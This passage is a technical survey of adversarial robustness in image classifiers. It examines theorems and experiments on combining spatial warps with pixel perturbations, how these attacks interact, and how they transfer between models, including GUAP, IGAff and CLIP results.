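A rough calculation suggests that the pattern is common on this task. If the weak features have equal weights, the warp attacker looks for the most misleading value among the positions within reach. On average, that value lies about 2.2 standard deviations from the mean with 48 alternatives and about 1.6 with 11. When the strong feature has its typical value of 1, an attacker limited to a quarter of the positions can therefore do about 80% of the full warp's harm.

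### How far the assumptions of Theorem 4 matter

The ordering of the weights is reasonable for this task, since the most accurate linear classifier on unaltered data, with α = 2 and n = 200, gives the strong feature a weight of 4 and each weak feature about 0.14. The construction also works under weaker conditions than the theorem states. The strong feature's weight must differ from that of a nearby position, and some weight outside the N positions must be nonzero. If all the weights within reach are equal, moving the strong feature has no effect and mixing gains nothing.

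The theorem differs more seriously from real images in how it shrinks the budget. In the theorem, a share β leaves the attacker βN positions, so half of 49 positions is about 24. In their experiments, Tramèr and Boneh instead shrink the maximum shift and angle, and half of a 3-pixel shift reaches only 9 whole-pixel positions. The proof's β = 2/49 would allow a shift of about 0.12 pixel, so the attacker could not make the corresponding swap in those experiments. Even so, their split-budget attacks on neural networks gained more from mixing in a warp than from mixing two norms.

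Interpolation also changes the result for very small warps. Under bilinear interpolation, shifting an image along a row by a fraction s of a pixel gives 1 − s times the original plus s times the image shifted by a whole pixel. On a linear classifier, a half-pixel shift therefore does exactly half the harm of a whole-pixel shift. If the budget is one pixel along one axis, splitting the budget gains nothing, just as in Claim 3. The swap model would predict a gain with N = 3 because it has no fractional moves.

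With longer shifts, the harm can again come early. If a classifier depends on a one-pixel detail, the first pixel of a 3-pixel shift may do all the damage. An attacker can then get the warp's full effect with one third of the warp budget and still have two thirds of the pixel-perturbation budget. The gain from mixing therefore depends on the detail in the image and the size of the warp budget.

### A linear limit with full budgets

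Rowe and colleagues analyse full budgets on nearly the same task. Their Theorem 4.1 states that no linear classifier without a constant term can exceed 50% accuracy against the combined attack. The theorem assumes that η is at least 1/√n, where n now counts all the features, that ε is 2η, and that N is n/8. Without an attack, linear classifiers can exceed 99% accuracy on this kind of task.

The margin calculation gives a short proof. The attacker moves the strong feature to the position with the smallest weight within reach, w_min. If w_min is zero or negative, the strong feature is of no help there. If it is positive, the strong feature contributes w_min, less the 2η·w_min that the pixel attack removes. After the pixel attack, each of the other N − 1 features within reach lowers the average margin by at least η·w_min, and the features outside cannot help either. The average margin is at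 most

w_min · (1 − η(N + 1))

This is zero or negative when η(N + 1) is at least 1, and the classifier is right at most half the time. With the stated η and N, this requires n to be at least 48. The theorem gives 24 because the printed proof contains an arithmetic error. At n = 24, a classifier that adds up the three features within reach can still have about 55% accuracy if the strong feature always matches the label. The correction makes no difference for images, since even an MNIST digit has 784 pixels.

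Rowe and colleagues also model the warp as a swap, which they compare to nearest-neighbour interpolation, but their experiments use bilinear interpolation. They note that the limit may not apply to sufficiently deep networks, and some of the networks they trained kept useful accuracy against combined attacks.

### Classifiers that ignore warps

*Can we have it all?* (Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, 2021) shows that if a classifier gives an image the same label after every permitted warp, warping the image first adds nothing to a pixel attack. Adding a perturbation after the warp has the same effect on such a classifier as reversing the warp on the perturbation and adding the result to the original image. The argument applies only to warps that rearrange pixels without changing their values, such as a quarter turn. A 10-degree rotation interpolates between pixels, so some perturbations of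 the rotated image have no counterpart on the original.

Making a classifier invariant to warps can make it more vulnerable to pixel perturbations. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge et al., 2021) considers two grey images, one with a white dot and the other with a black dot. It uses circular shifts, in which pixels that leave one side return on the other. A linear classifier that is invariant to these shifts can use only the average brightness of the image. This reduces the L_2 gap between the two classes from 2 to 2/√n for images with n pixels, which is about 0.06 for a 32×32 image.

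The effect is greater still for an L_infinity perturbation. If grey is 0 and the white dot is 1, lowering every pixel of an n-pixel image by 1/n cancels the dot's effect on the average. For 1,024 pixels, that is about 0.001 per pixel. A classifier that uses only the dot's pixel resists any change smaller than 1, but it fails if the image shifts by one pixel.

Singla and colleagues prove that a two-layer convolutional network of infinite width, trained on two opposite images, has the same decision boundary as the shift-invariant linear classifier. They also found the 1/√n pattern on the dot images in real networks, which do not meet the proof's assumptions.

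Kamath and colleagues also prove a trade-off for random warps rather than worst-case ones. Let a be a classifier's accuracy under the pixel attack, s its accuracy under random warps, and p the share of images whose strong feature matches the label. Their theorem amounts to a + s(1 − p)/p ≤ 1. If p is close to 1/2, the two accuracies cannot add up to much more than 100%. If p is 0.95, a classifier that reads only the strong feature reaches 95% on both, because the warps in this task leave that feature in place. The theorem is therefore weaker evidence of a conflict than Theorem 2, in which the warp attacks the strong feature. The supplement to *Can we have it all?* acknowledges a gap between this theorem and the gradual trade-off in the experiments.

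*Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion about equivariant networks, whose internal features move in a predictable way when the image moves. It argues that this built-in symmetry gives smoother gradients and larger provable margins. This does not refute the dot example, where the invariant classifier is already perfectly smooth and fails because the classes lie too close together. The paper defines adversarial perturbations only as additive changes of bounded norm, so its analysis does not extend to combined attacks.

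### What carries over to deep networks

For a deep network, the margin losses from the warp and the pixel perturbation no longer add exactly. Let W(A) be the margin lost to a warp A, and P(A) the further margin lost to the best pixel perturbation of the warped image. The combined attack reduces the margin by the largest value of W(A) + P(A) over all permitted warps. P is the same after every warp for a linear classifier, but it can vary for a deep network because warps may move the image into regions where small pixel changes have more or less effect. The total loss can be above or below the sum of the two separate losses, though it is never below the larger of them.

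Theorem 2 applies to deep networks, but only on data like the artificial task's. Tramèr and Boneh caution that such distributions are much simpler than real data, and that results on them do not necessarily mean adversarial examples are inevitable. Photographs contain many strong features in related positions, so a network might recognise a moved object by its shape, which it could not do in the artificial task.

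Experiments by Sun and colleagues on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256, a set of larger photographs, suggest that the conflict applies to rotations and shifts but not to flow warps. As they trained networks against stronger pixel attacks, accuracy under rotations and shifts tended to fall, in line with Theorem 2, while accuracy under flow warps rose. Sun and colleagues observe that flow attacks tend to rearrange pixels within small regions, whereas rotations and shifts transform the whole shape. They explain the results with saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects a network's output. Networks trained on pixel attacks or flow warps responded mainly to the outlines of objects, while those trained on rotations and shifts responded to pixels spread over more of the image. The maps are consistent with the idea that reliance on outlines caused the difference in accuracy, but they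 do not prove it.

No theorem from 2025 or 2026 appears to cover full-budget combinations of affine warps and pixel perturbations on deep networks, so the size of the combined effect in that setting still has to be measured experimentally.

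## Experiments on models trained for pixel perturbations

A norm-trained model is trained to resist pixel perturbations of unwarped images. To test whether this training helps outside the norm ball, researchers have attacked such models with warps, first alone and then together with a pixel perturbation. The tests in this section are white-box, meaning that the attacker knows the model and can compute its gradients. The tests that combine warps with pixel perturbations date from 2017 to 2022 and use convolutional networks, mostly on small images.

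### Warps alone

Engstrom and colleagues tested a small convolutional network on MNIST and a residual network, which is a deeper type of convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. They used the grid described earlier to search rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels. The table gives accuracy in percent on images with no pixel perturbation.

| Model | Unaltered images | Shifts only | Rotations only | Both |
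|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.31 | 89.80 | 70.98 | 26.02 |
| MNIST, norm-trained | 98.65 | 34.13 | 72.03 | 1.20 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.62 | 66.17 | 24.71 | 2.80 |
| CIFAR-10, norm-trained | 80.21 | 59.02 | 20.98 | 6.02 |

On CIFAR-10, norm training made little difference to robustness against shifts and rotations, after accounting for the norm-trained model's lower starting accuracy. Of the images each model originally classified correctly, the norm-trained model still got 74% right under the worst shift and 26% under the worst rotation, compared with 71% and 27% for the standard model.

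On MNIST, the model trained for pixel perturbations did far worse than the standard model under shifts and about the same under rotations. The result for shifts fits Tramèr and Boneh's theorem, in which a classifier that resists pixel perturbations has to rely on a feature that a warp can move. But the experiment used only one network of each kind, so it cannot show that reliance on such a feature caused the result.

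A weaker search that took the worst of ten random warps would have missed much of the drop in accuracy. Under that search, the norm-trained models had 51.18% accuracy on MNIST and 19.38% on CIFAR-10.

### Warps with a pixel perturbation

Engstrom and colleagues then ran PGD at various budgets ε in three ways: on the original image, after random warps, and with a grid search for the warp that reduced accuracy most when combined with PGD. They found that the reductions in accuracy from warps and from PGD were approximately additive. They support this with a graph of accuracy against ε but did not test additivity numerically.

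The accuracy losses from the warp and from PGD can add up only when the warp leaves enough accuracy to lose. The grid search alone reduced the norm-trained CIFAR-10 model to 6.02% accuracy, so PGD could lower it by at most another 6.02 points, however much it lowers accuracy on unwarped images. A single random warp left the same model with 58.33% accuracy, so PGD could lower it much further.

Zhang and Wang trained a Wide ResNet (a residual network with more channels per layer) with seven-step PGD. Their attacks took 20 steps from a random start, with a pixel budget of 8/255 and a flow warp of at most 0.3 pixel. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers).

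Two simple predictions help in reading the results. Neither comes from Zhang and Wang; both follow from their figures by arithmetic.

- **Independent failures.** Suppose that a failure under one attack says nothing about a failure under the other. On CIFAR-10, the pixel attack left 52.4% of the initially correct images correct, and the warp left 53.2%. Together they would leave 85.7 × 0.524 × 0.532 = 23.9%.
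- **Added losses.** The pixel attack cost 40.8 points and the warp 40.1. Subtracting both from 85.7 leaves 4.8%.

| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 85.7 | 59.9 | 93.9 |
| Pixel attack | 44.9 | 22.6 | 47.9 |
| Flow warp | 45.6 | 24.6 | 76.7 |
| Combined attack | 11.6 | 4.8 | 19.7 |
| Predicted, independent failures | 23.9 | 9.3 | 39.1 |
| Predicted, added losses | 4.8 | 0 | 30.7 |

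On all three datasets, the combined attack left about half the accuracy expected if the warp and the pixel perturbation caused errors independently. It reduced accuracy by less than the sum of their separate losses on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but by more than that sum on SVHN.

The halving is not a general rule either. Zhang and Wang also tested models trained with Bilateral, a method that uses single-step pixel attacks and softens the training labels. Under the combined attack, the models' accuracy was 35.8% on CIFAR-10, 14.5% on CIFAR-100 and 35.0% on SVHN. If the warp and the pixel perturbation caused errors independently, it would have been 34.4%, 8.3% and 43.0%. These models may be less robust than they seem, because the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy was 90.5% after a single-step attack, the kind used in training, but 58.4% after 20 steps. A more thorough search might lower the combined figures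 too.

### Whether the larger set explains the damage

The fall in accuracy from 44.9% to 11.6% does not by itself show that the warp and the pixel perturbation reinforce each other. The combined attack's allowed set contains those of both separate attacks, so it would be expected to do more damage even without reinforcement. A union attack, which succeeds on an image if either separate attack does, would also lower accuracy, because some images that withstand the pixel attack fail under the warp.

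The attacks therefore interact if the combined attack fools the model on images where both separate attacks fail. The added-losses figure is also the lowest accuracy that a union attack could leave, which happens when no image fools the model under both attacks. On SVHN, the model must have classified at least 30.7% of the test images correctly under both separate attacks, but it classified only 19.7% correctly under the combined attack. At least 11% of the test images therefore fooled the model only under the combined attack. The CIFAR results don't show whether the attacks interact, because the combined accuracy there is above the lowest accuracy a union attack could leave.

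Even the SVHN result depends on how thoroughly the separate attacks searched. The combined attack used two gradient evaluations per step, and each separate attack used one. PGD can also miss many failures on this dataset. Hsiung and colleagues tested an SVHN model trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on unaltered images against robustness. The model had 53.3% accuracy after 20 steps of PGD and 44.2% after AutoAttack. A similar 9-point gap in Zhang and Wang's test would account for most of the 11%.

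There is indirect evidence from CIFAR-10 that the changes interact. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) gives results for an L_infinity-trained model under twelve attacks, including pixel perturbations, a flow warp and artificial snow. The model's accuracy was 84.51% on unaltered images and 13.2% when an image counted as correct only if it withstood all twelve attacks. If the failures had been independent, the second figure would have been only about 1%, so the same images tended to fail under different attacks.

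If pixel and flow attacks overlap in this way on Zhang and Wang's model, its accuracy under a union attack would be above 23.9%. Its accuracy under the combined attack is 11.6%, so at least 12% of the images would fool the model only when the two attacks are combined. But the overlap between one pixel attack and one warp may be smaller, because some of the twelve attacks resemble one another and so overlap more.

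Better experiments could measure the interaction directly. The simplest would give all three attacks the same amount of computation, record the result for every image, and count the images on which only the combined attack fools the model. Another would apply warps chosen without regard to the pixel attack, keep the images that the model still classifies correctly, and run PGD on both the warped and unwarped versions of those images. If a smaller share of the warped versions withstood PGD, the warp would have weakened the model's resistance to pixel perturbations. Both versions should come from the same images because those that the model still classifies correctly after the warp may be easier than average.

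Tramèr and Boneh's split-budget attack is another way to address the objection that combined attacks have a larger set of images to choose from. Jordan and colleagues instead compared attacks using automatic measures of visual similarity, and found that combined attacks caused many more errors than single ones at the same or lower measured distortion. This comparison removes the advantage of the larger set only to the extent that these measures reflect what people see.

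Two kinds of change can interact, as Engstrom and colleagues' grid results show for rotations and shifts. On MNIST, shifts alone lowered the standard model's accuracy by 9.5 points and rotations alone by 28.3, so the model classified at least 61% of the images correctly under every warp in both separate grids. It classified only 26% correctly under every warp in the combined grid. At least 35% of the images were therefore misclassified only when a rotation and a shift were combined. A failed gradient search cannot explain the difference, because the attacker tried every warp on each grid.

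### The claim that the two attacks are orthogonal

Engstrom and colleagues describe robustness to warps and robustness to pixel perturbations as largely "orthogonal". They say this because training for pixel perturbations did not make models more robust to rotations and shifts, and because combining the two attacks reduced accuracy by roughly the sum of their separate reductions.

Zhang and Wang disagree because training on pixel perturbations did help against their flow warps. It raised accuracy under the warp from 0.1% to 45.6% on CIFAR-10, from 0.0% to 24.6% on CIFAR-100 and from 7.3% to 76.7% on SVHN. Training on flow warps also helped against pixel perturbations, though much less. A CIFAR-10 model trained this way had 18.7% accuracy under PGD, versus 0.0% for a standard model. They conclude that the two attacks partly overlap, since both change pixel values.

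Much of this disagreement comes from the type of warp. If two neighbouring pixels differ by 0.1, a shift of 0.3 pixel between them changes a value by about 0.03, which is within a pixel budget of 8/255. In areas of low contrast, a small flow warp therefore produces changes that norm training already covers. Large shifts and rotations move whole shapes and change many pixels by much more. This agrees with the contrast Sun and colleagues found between flow warps and rotations or shifts.

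Newer results in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* suggest that the benefit may go only from pixel training to warps. The L_infinity-trained model had 43.49% accuracy under the flow warp, while a model trained on that warp had only 1.45% under the L_infinity attack. Pixel training does not always help, since a model trained on L_2 perturbations had 5.27% accuracy under the flow warp. These figures depend on the budgets, so they do not show that one kind of training is better in general.

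"Orthogonal" can also mean that the attacks do not interact when an attacker uses both on one image, a separate claim that a model's training results cannot settle. On SVHN, norm training gave good protection against the flow warp alone, but the same model had only 19.7% accuracy when the attacker added pixel perturbations. An additive loss of accuracy does not imply a lack of interaction either. If the model tends to misclassify the same images under both attacks, a union attack lowers accuracy by less than the sum of the two separate losses. A combined attack that reaches the sum must then also have fooled the model on images that it classified correctly under each attack alone.

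### Rotations with colour and pixel changes

Hsiung and colleagues tested actual rotations, some of them on larger photographs. On ImageNet, they attacked two norm-trained ResNet-50 models with rotations of up to 10 degrees and an L_infinity budget of 4/255. The table gives the percentage of images, among those the model initially classified correctly, on which each attack fooled it. The two predictions are again calculated by simple arithmetic from the results of the separate attacks.

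| Attack or prediction | Multi-step PGD training | Fast single-step training |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation alone | 19.9 | 29.8 |
| Pixel attack alone | 46.3 | 48.9 |
| Rotation, then pixel attack | 60.6 | 66.6 |
| Predicted, independent failures | 57.0 | 64.1 |
| Predicted, added losses | 66.2 | 78.7 |

For both models, the result is only a few points above the prediction for independent failures. Either the interaction was weaker than in Zhang and Wang's tests, or the search missed more of it. The separate pixel attack had 20 steps, while the combined attack had only ten for each change. The rotation search used gradients, which can miss the most harmful angle.

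Tests on CIFAR-10 that also changed the hue gave stronger signs of an interaction. Hsiung and colleagues allowed any change of hue, rotations of up to 10 degrees and pixel perturbations of up to 8/255. A ResNet-50 trained against norm-bounded pixel perturbations had 87.0% accuracy on unaltered images, 70.8% after the hue attack alone, 79.5% after rotation alone and 53.5% after PGD alone. If the three separate losses were added together, accuracy would fall to 29.8%, but the combined attack reduced it to 18.8%.

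A weak pixel search does not explain this gap. If AutoAttack's stronger result of 49.2% replaces the 53.5%, adding the losses still predicts 25.5% accuracy. The same calculation also overpredicts accuracy for three other norm-trained models, by 4 to 7 points. Some images must have been misclassified only under a combination, unless the separate searches for hue and rotation missed that many failures. On SVHN, however, the calculation predicts 32.3% for a TRADES model, close to the measured 32.1%, so that result shows no clear sign of an interaction.

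Part of the CIFAR-10 effect could come from the hue change rather than the rotation. When a change in colour saturation replaced the rotation, the same ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 30.8%, exactly what would be expected if the separate accuracy losses added together, using the AutoAttack figure for the pixel perturbation. Rotation therefore seems to have contributed to the interaction, but these tests do not show whether it interacted with the hue change, the pixel perturbation or both.

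Adding a colour change can make an attack much stronger, even against adversarially trained models. *Functional Adversarial Attacks* reduced one such CIFAR-10 model to 3.6% accuracy by combining a colour change with other attacks. Low accuracy under an attack that combines many changes is therefore weak evidence about the effect of warps alone.

### Recent robust models, vision transformers and CLIP

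Models trained for pixel perturbations have improved a great deal since these experiments. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust and ordinary models, reports AutoAttack accuracies of up to 64% on both CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and ImageNet at 4/255. The PGD-trained ImageNet model that Hsiung and colleagues tested had 28.9%. One of the best current ImageNet models, a Swin-L vision transformer, has 62.12% under AutoAttack. The older accuracies under combined attacks may therefore not hold for current models.

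Models that do better against pixel attacks do not necessarily do better against combined attacks. Hsiung and colleagues ranked the ten best CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust models, under AutoAttack and under two versions of their own composite attack. The AutoAttack ranking correlated only weakly with the two composite rankings, at 0.36 and 0.38, where 1 would mean the same order. The researchers take this as a sign that norm-based evaluation is incomplete. The evidence is weak, because correlations of this size can easily arise by chance with ten models, and the two composite rankings correlated even less with each other, at 0.16.

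CLIP is trained on pairs of images and captions, and it classifies an image by comparing it with written descriptions. *R-TPT* (2025) reports that ordinary CLIP has 0.1% accuracy on ImageNet under a pixel attack with a small budget. Adding a warp could hardly lower this further, so a test at this budget would not show whether the warp and the perturbation interact. The defence in *R-TPT*, which adjusts CLIP's text prompts for each test image, raises accuracy to 47.7%, which would be enough for a useful test.

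Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a possible reason why a model might still do badly on such a test. They studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with high confidence. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, this set extended in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions of image space, while natural photographs of a class occupied about 20. Almost any image is therefore close to one that the network confidently mislabels. Among 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were more robust, but even the best networks' sets had far more dimensions than natural photographs.

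If this account is right, a warp that takes an image out of the region protected by training could leave it so close to a wrong class that a small pixel perturbation would cause a misclassification. Salvatore and colleagues measured robustness with L_infinity perturbations of 8/255, so their results support this idea only indirectly. A brief search of preprints from 2024 to 2026 found no white-box test that combines affine warps with PGD on recent robust models, vision transformers or CLIP.

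## Transfer to other models and to defences that transform the input

An attacker often cannot see a classifier's parameters or compute its gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker crafts the image on another network, the source model, and then uses it against the classifier. In a query attack, the attacker sends the classifier many versions of an image and uses its outputs to choose each new version. A query attack can succeed without transfer because the attacker fits the image to the classifier itself.

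Researchers make three claims about warps and transfer. Some claim that an image with both a warp and a pixel perturbation transfers to other models. Some claim that the warp makes it transfer better than a pixel perturbation alone would. Others claim that a pixel perturbation transfers better if they warp images while computing it, even though the final image contains no warp. Warping only during the computation has produced clear gains, but the resulting images stay inside the norm ball.

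### One warp and one noise pattern for every image

A universal attack makes the same change to every image. In *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2020) extended this idea to combined attacks with GUAP, which learns one flow warp and one pixel perturbation with an L_infinity budget. The warp is not affine, so the results may not hold for large rotations and shifts.

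GUAP trains a small network, the generator, to produce the warp and the noise. In each training step, it

1. feeds a fixed random vector to the generator, which returns a flow and a noise pattern;
2. rescales both to their budgets;
3. warps a batch of training images with the flow, adds the noise and clips the pixel values to the range from 0 to 1;
4. runs the images through the source model and adjusts the generator to raise the loss.

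The attacker can then apply the finished warp and noise to any new image without further computation. The loss in step 4 is log(1 + L), where L is the usual loss, because L has no upper limit and a few badly misclassified images could otherwise dominate the average.

The noise budget is 0.03 or 0.04, roughly 8/255 or 10/255. The warp budget, τ = 0.1, limits the root-mean-square difference between the displacements of neighbouring pixels. This restricts how unevenly the warp moves the picture, but the formula on its own allows the whole picture to shift any distance, because neighbouring displacements are then identical. τ is therefore hard to compare with Zhang and Wang's limit of 0.3 pixel per displacement.

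On ImageNet, GUAP was trained on 10,000 training images. The table gives the percentage of the 50,000 validation images whose predicted label changed. In each column, the attacked model is also the source model.

| Attack | VGG16 | VGG19 | ResNet152 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise 0.04 | 97.06 | 94.80 | 95.15 | 90.60 |
| Noise 0.03 and warp | 98.25 | 97.00 | 96.74 | 94.42 |
| Noise 0.04 and warp | 98.47 | 99.24 | 99.03 | 97.82 |

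At the same noise budget, adding the warp raised the attack's success rate on all four models. On GoogLeNet, the share of images that kept their label fell from 9.4% to 2.2%. The warp with the smaller noise budget also succeeded more often than the larger noise budget alone. On CIFAR-10, at equal noise, the warp raised the success rate by 5.3 points on VGG19 and by about one point on each of the other two networks.

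These are white-box results, because the generator trains on gradients from the attacked model. They show that one warp and one noise pattern can work on new images, but they don't measure transfer to new models. GUAP needs few training images for this. With 500, the warp combined with noise of 0.03 still changed GoogLeNet's label on more than 60% of the validation images.

A universal pattern is much weaker against a norm-trained model. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2023) tested a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network with a noise budget of 8/255 in *Generalizing universal adversarial perturbations for deep neural networks*, the journal version of the GUAP paper. Its accuracy fell from 86.07% on unaltered images to 85.43% with universal noise and 81.06% with both universal noise and a warp. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 95.46% to 18.87% with the noise and 10.90% with both. Running 20 steps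 of PGD on each image separately reduced the PGD-trained network's accuracy to 55.87%.

### Whether the warp improves GUAP's transfer

The caption of the transfer table in the 2020 paper swaps the source and target models. It labels the rows as the source models and the columns as the models under attack. But Zhang and colleagues write in the text that the pattern learned on GoogLeNet fooled all the other models on more than 82% of images, which is true only if the columns are the sources. The journal version prints the same numbers with the source models labelled, and its labels match the text. The difference is large for some pairs. According to the caption, a pattern learned on VGG16 would fool ResNet152 on 92.62% of images, but the correct figure is 34.75%.

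The 2020 table also has no results for noise alone, so it cannot show whether the warp helped. The journal version adds those results. Each cell in the next table gives two success rates, first for noise of 0.04 without a warp, then for noise of 0.03 with a warp.

| Source model | On VGG16 | On VGG19 | On ResNet152 | On GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | – | 90.96 / 93.95 | 35.35 / 34.75 | 52.37 / 41.59 |
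| VGG19 | 89.91 / 90.09 | – | 27.30 / 31.97 | 26.60 / 31.68 |
| ResNet152 | 88.87 / 92.62 | 85.79 / 92.77 | – | 64.47 / 57.95 |
| GoogLeNet | 82.57 / 93.76 | 81.41 / 93.04 | 59.83 / 82.19 | – |

Combined images transferred between these models at rates from 32% to 94%. Images from every source model often fooled both VGG networks. Patterns learned on a VGG network transferred well to the other VGG network but poorly to the rest.

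The evidence that the warp improves transfer is weaker. The version with the warp did better for nine of the twelve pairs and worse for three. The average success rate across all twelve rose from 65.5% to 69.7%. Nearly all of this gain came from patterns learned on GoogLeNet. For the nine pairs with another source model, the average gain was 0.6 percentage points.

The version with the warp also has less noise, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the warp. The gains are more convincing because extra noise cannot explain them, but the smaller noise budget might have caused the three losses. Zhang and colleagues also trained GUAP with a warp and noise of 0.04. Including that version in their transfer table would have separated the effect of the warp from that of the noise. The table also omits the spread over repeated training runs, so a difference of a few points could be due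 to chance.

Older universal attacks sometimes transferred better than GUAP. NAG, which uses noise alone, learned a pattern on VGG19 that fooled ResNet152 on 65.43% of images and GoogLeNet on 74.48%. GUAP with a warp fooled each network on about 32%. The journal version suggests that GUAP fits simple source models too closely and that the warp makes this worse. The results from VGG16 are consistent with this, but GUAP trained on VGG19 transferred better to both networks with the warp than without it.

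All four models are convolutional networks from the mid-2010s, so the table does not cover transfer to vision transformers or to norm-trained models.

### Colour changes with affine warps

Chen, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Explore the Transformation Space for Adversarial Images*, claim that their attack transfers better than the Carlini-Wagner attack. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest pixel perturbation that makes a model choose a particular wrong label by a set margin, called the confidence. A higher confidence requires a larger perturbation and usually gives better transfer.

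The two-phase attack by Chen and colleagues starts from the original image, its mirror image or a copy rotated by a quarter turn. A gradient search then finds a small affine warp and a set of colour changes that together produce the wrong label. To change the colours, the attacker groups the pixels by the nearest of 16 preset colours. Each group has its own matrix of 12 numbers, which turns its pixels' red, green and blue values into new ones. The search is also designed to keep the result similar to the starting image.

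The attack adds no norm-bounded pixel perturbation, so it is not a combined attack as defined earlier. Its final images are still further from the originals than Carlini-Wagner images. On CIFAR-10, the average L_2 distance was 3.73, compared with 0.86 for Carlini-Wagner.

For the transfer test, Chen and colleagues made 900 adversarial images on a small CIFAR-10 network, using nine wrong labels for each of 100 photographs. They then retrained the network from scratch on the same data. The table gives the retrained network's accuracy on these images, in percent.

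| Attack | Confidence 0 | Confidence 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Colour changes and affine warp | 68.56 | 29.44 |
| Carlini-Wagner, L_infinity | 82.78 | 70.78 |
| Carlini-Wagner, L_2 | 82.78 | 70.67 |

At confidence 30, the new copy misclassified about 71% of the colour-and-affine images and 29% of the Carlini-Wagner images. The difference is large, but the test is narrow because the two networks differ only in their training run. Transfer to a different kind of network is usually harder, as the GUAP results show.

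The two attacks also did not change the images by comparable amounts. When Chen and colleagues raised the confidence of their attack from 0 to 30, the average similarity between the adversarial and original images fell from 0.96 to 0.77, on a scale where 1 means identical. They give no matching figure for the Carlini-Wagner images at confidence 30. Their attack's better transfer may simply reflect a larger change to the images.

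The warp probably contributed little to the transfer, and the colour changes probably account for most of it. Chen and colleagues measure the warp's size as the square root of the summed squared differences between the affine matrix and the one that leaves the image unchanged. The average was 0.0046 at confidence 0 and 0.0122 at confidence 30. If positions run from −1 to 1 across the picture, as is usual in spatial transformer networks, a warp of size 0.0122 moves each pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by at most about a third of a pixel. A transfer test with colour changes alone would have shown how much the warp contributed, but the study does not include one.

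The new copy was only 25.22% accurate on adversarial images that started from a quarter turn. The turn alone may have caused most of these errors, because the copy's training data contained no added rotations. Chen and colleagues give no accuracy for photographs changed only by a quarter turn, so this is unconfirmed.

Chen and colleagues also retrained the network with added images containing L_infinity perturbations of up to 0.05. Accuracy on the confidence-30 images rose by 5 to 6 points for both attacks, to 34.89% for the colour-and-affine attack and 77.22% for the L_infinity version of Carlini-Wagner.

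### Affine warps with repeated queries

Echim, Preda and colleagues (2025), in *IGAff*, tested two affine attacks on newer networks, including two vision transformers. They call the attacks black-box because neither needs gradients, but both need the classifier's loss on each image tried. The attacker can calculate this loss from the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The attacker chooses each image by querying the same classifier that the image is meant to fool, so the results are not evidence of transfer.

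The simpler attack uses affine warps alone. It draws random rotations of up to 3 degrees, shifts of up to 5% of the image size, scale changes of up to 5% and shears of up to 1 degree. It repeats this seven times and keeps the warps with the highest loss. The published algorithm compares the loss of whole batches of images, so it keeps or rejects all the warps in a batch together. With up to 32 images in a batch, a warp that raises the loss on one image may be discarded because the other warps in its batch did not. The results are therefore probably close to those of random warps, which an attacker could apply without a source model or any queries.

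The stronger attack is a genetic algorithm that adds noise. It keeps three copies of each batch and runs for seven rounds. In each round, every copy has a 30% chance of getting a new random warp and new random noise. The algorithm may then swap the upper parts of two copies, and it carries the copy with the highest loss into the next round. The attack runs the classifier 21 times per image.

The next table shows the percentage of the classifier's original accuracy that each attack removed. The first number in each cell is for affine warps alone and the second is for the genetic algorithm.

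| Model | Caltech-256 | Food-101 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 12.7 / 41.5 | 17.7 / 55.2 | 25.8 / 60.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 14.0 / 39.4 | 17.2 / 53.7 | 24.2 / 60.9 |
| Swin Transformer V2 | 11.7 / 43.1 | 11.9 / 56.1 | 10.8 / 59.6 |
| Vision Transformer | 3.8 / 30.2 | 3.9 / 49.8 | 4.9 / 64.0 |

Of the four models, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 are convolutional networks and the other two are transformers. Small affine warps reduced the transformers' accuracy less, especially that of the Vision Transformer, which lost at most 5% of its accuracy. With the genetic algorithm, the differences between models mostly disappeared. Echim and colleagues conclude that transformers are significantly more vulnerable to this attack, but the Vision Transformer lost the least accuracy on two of the three datasets.

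The genetic algorithm does not limit the norm of the total noise. Each time it adds noise, every pixel gains a random value between 0 and 0.1, which brightens the image by 0.05 on average. At least one of the three copies receives noise in about 66% of rounds. If the copy with new noise always has the highest loss, the final image receives noise about 4.6 times in seven rounds and brightens by about 0.23 before any clipping, which is more than seven times a budget of 8/255.

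Much of the damage could therefore come from noise and brightness, and little from the warp. Echim and colleagues did not run the algorithm with noise alone, but they found that success rose with the strength of the noise. More rounds raised the genetic algorithm's success by up to 45 points and the affine attack's by at most 4. The warps in the genetic algorithm also build up over the rounds, so this comparison does not fully separate the effect of the warp from that of noise and brightness.

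### Pixel perturbations fitted to many warps

A pixel perturbation can depend on the exact position of each pixel, which makes it fragile. In an invented example, a linear classifier for 1,000-pixel images has weights that alternate between 1.5 and −0.5, and the correct class has a positive score. Each pixel can change by at most 0.03. The most harmful perturbation darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.03 and brightens the others by 0.03, which lowers the score by 0.03 × 1,000 = 30.

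If the picture and its perturbation then shift sideways by one pixel, each change is multiplied by a weight it wasn't chosen for. Ignoring the border, the perturbation now raises the score by 30, which helps the classifier. An attacker who expects either position can instead darken every pixel by 0.03. This lowers the score by only 15, less than the first perturbation does on the unshifted image, but it works in both positions.

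Attackers can find such perturbations for a deep network by maximising the average loss over many warps:

average over a of L( F_a(x + d), y ), with no value in d larger than ε

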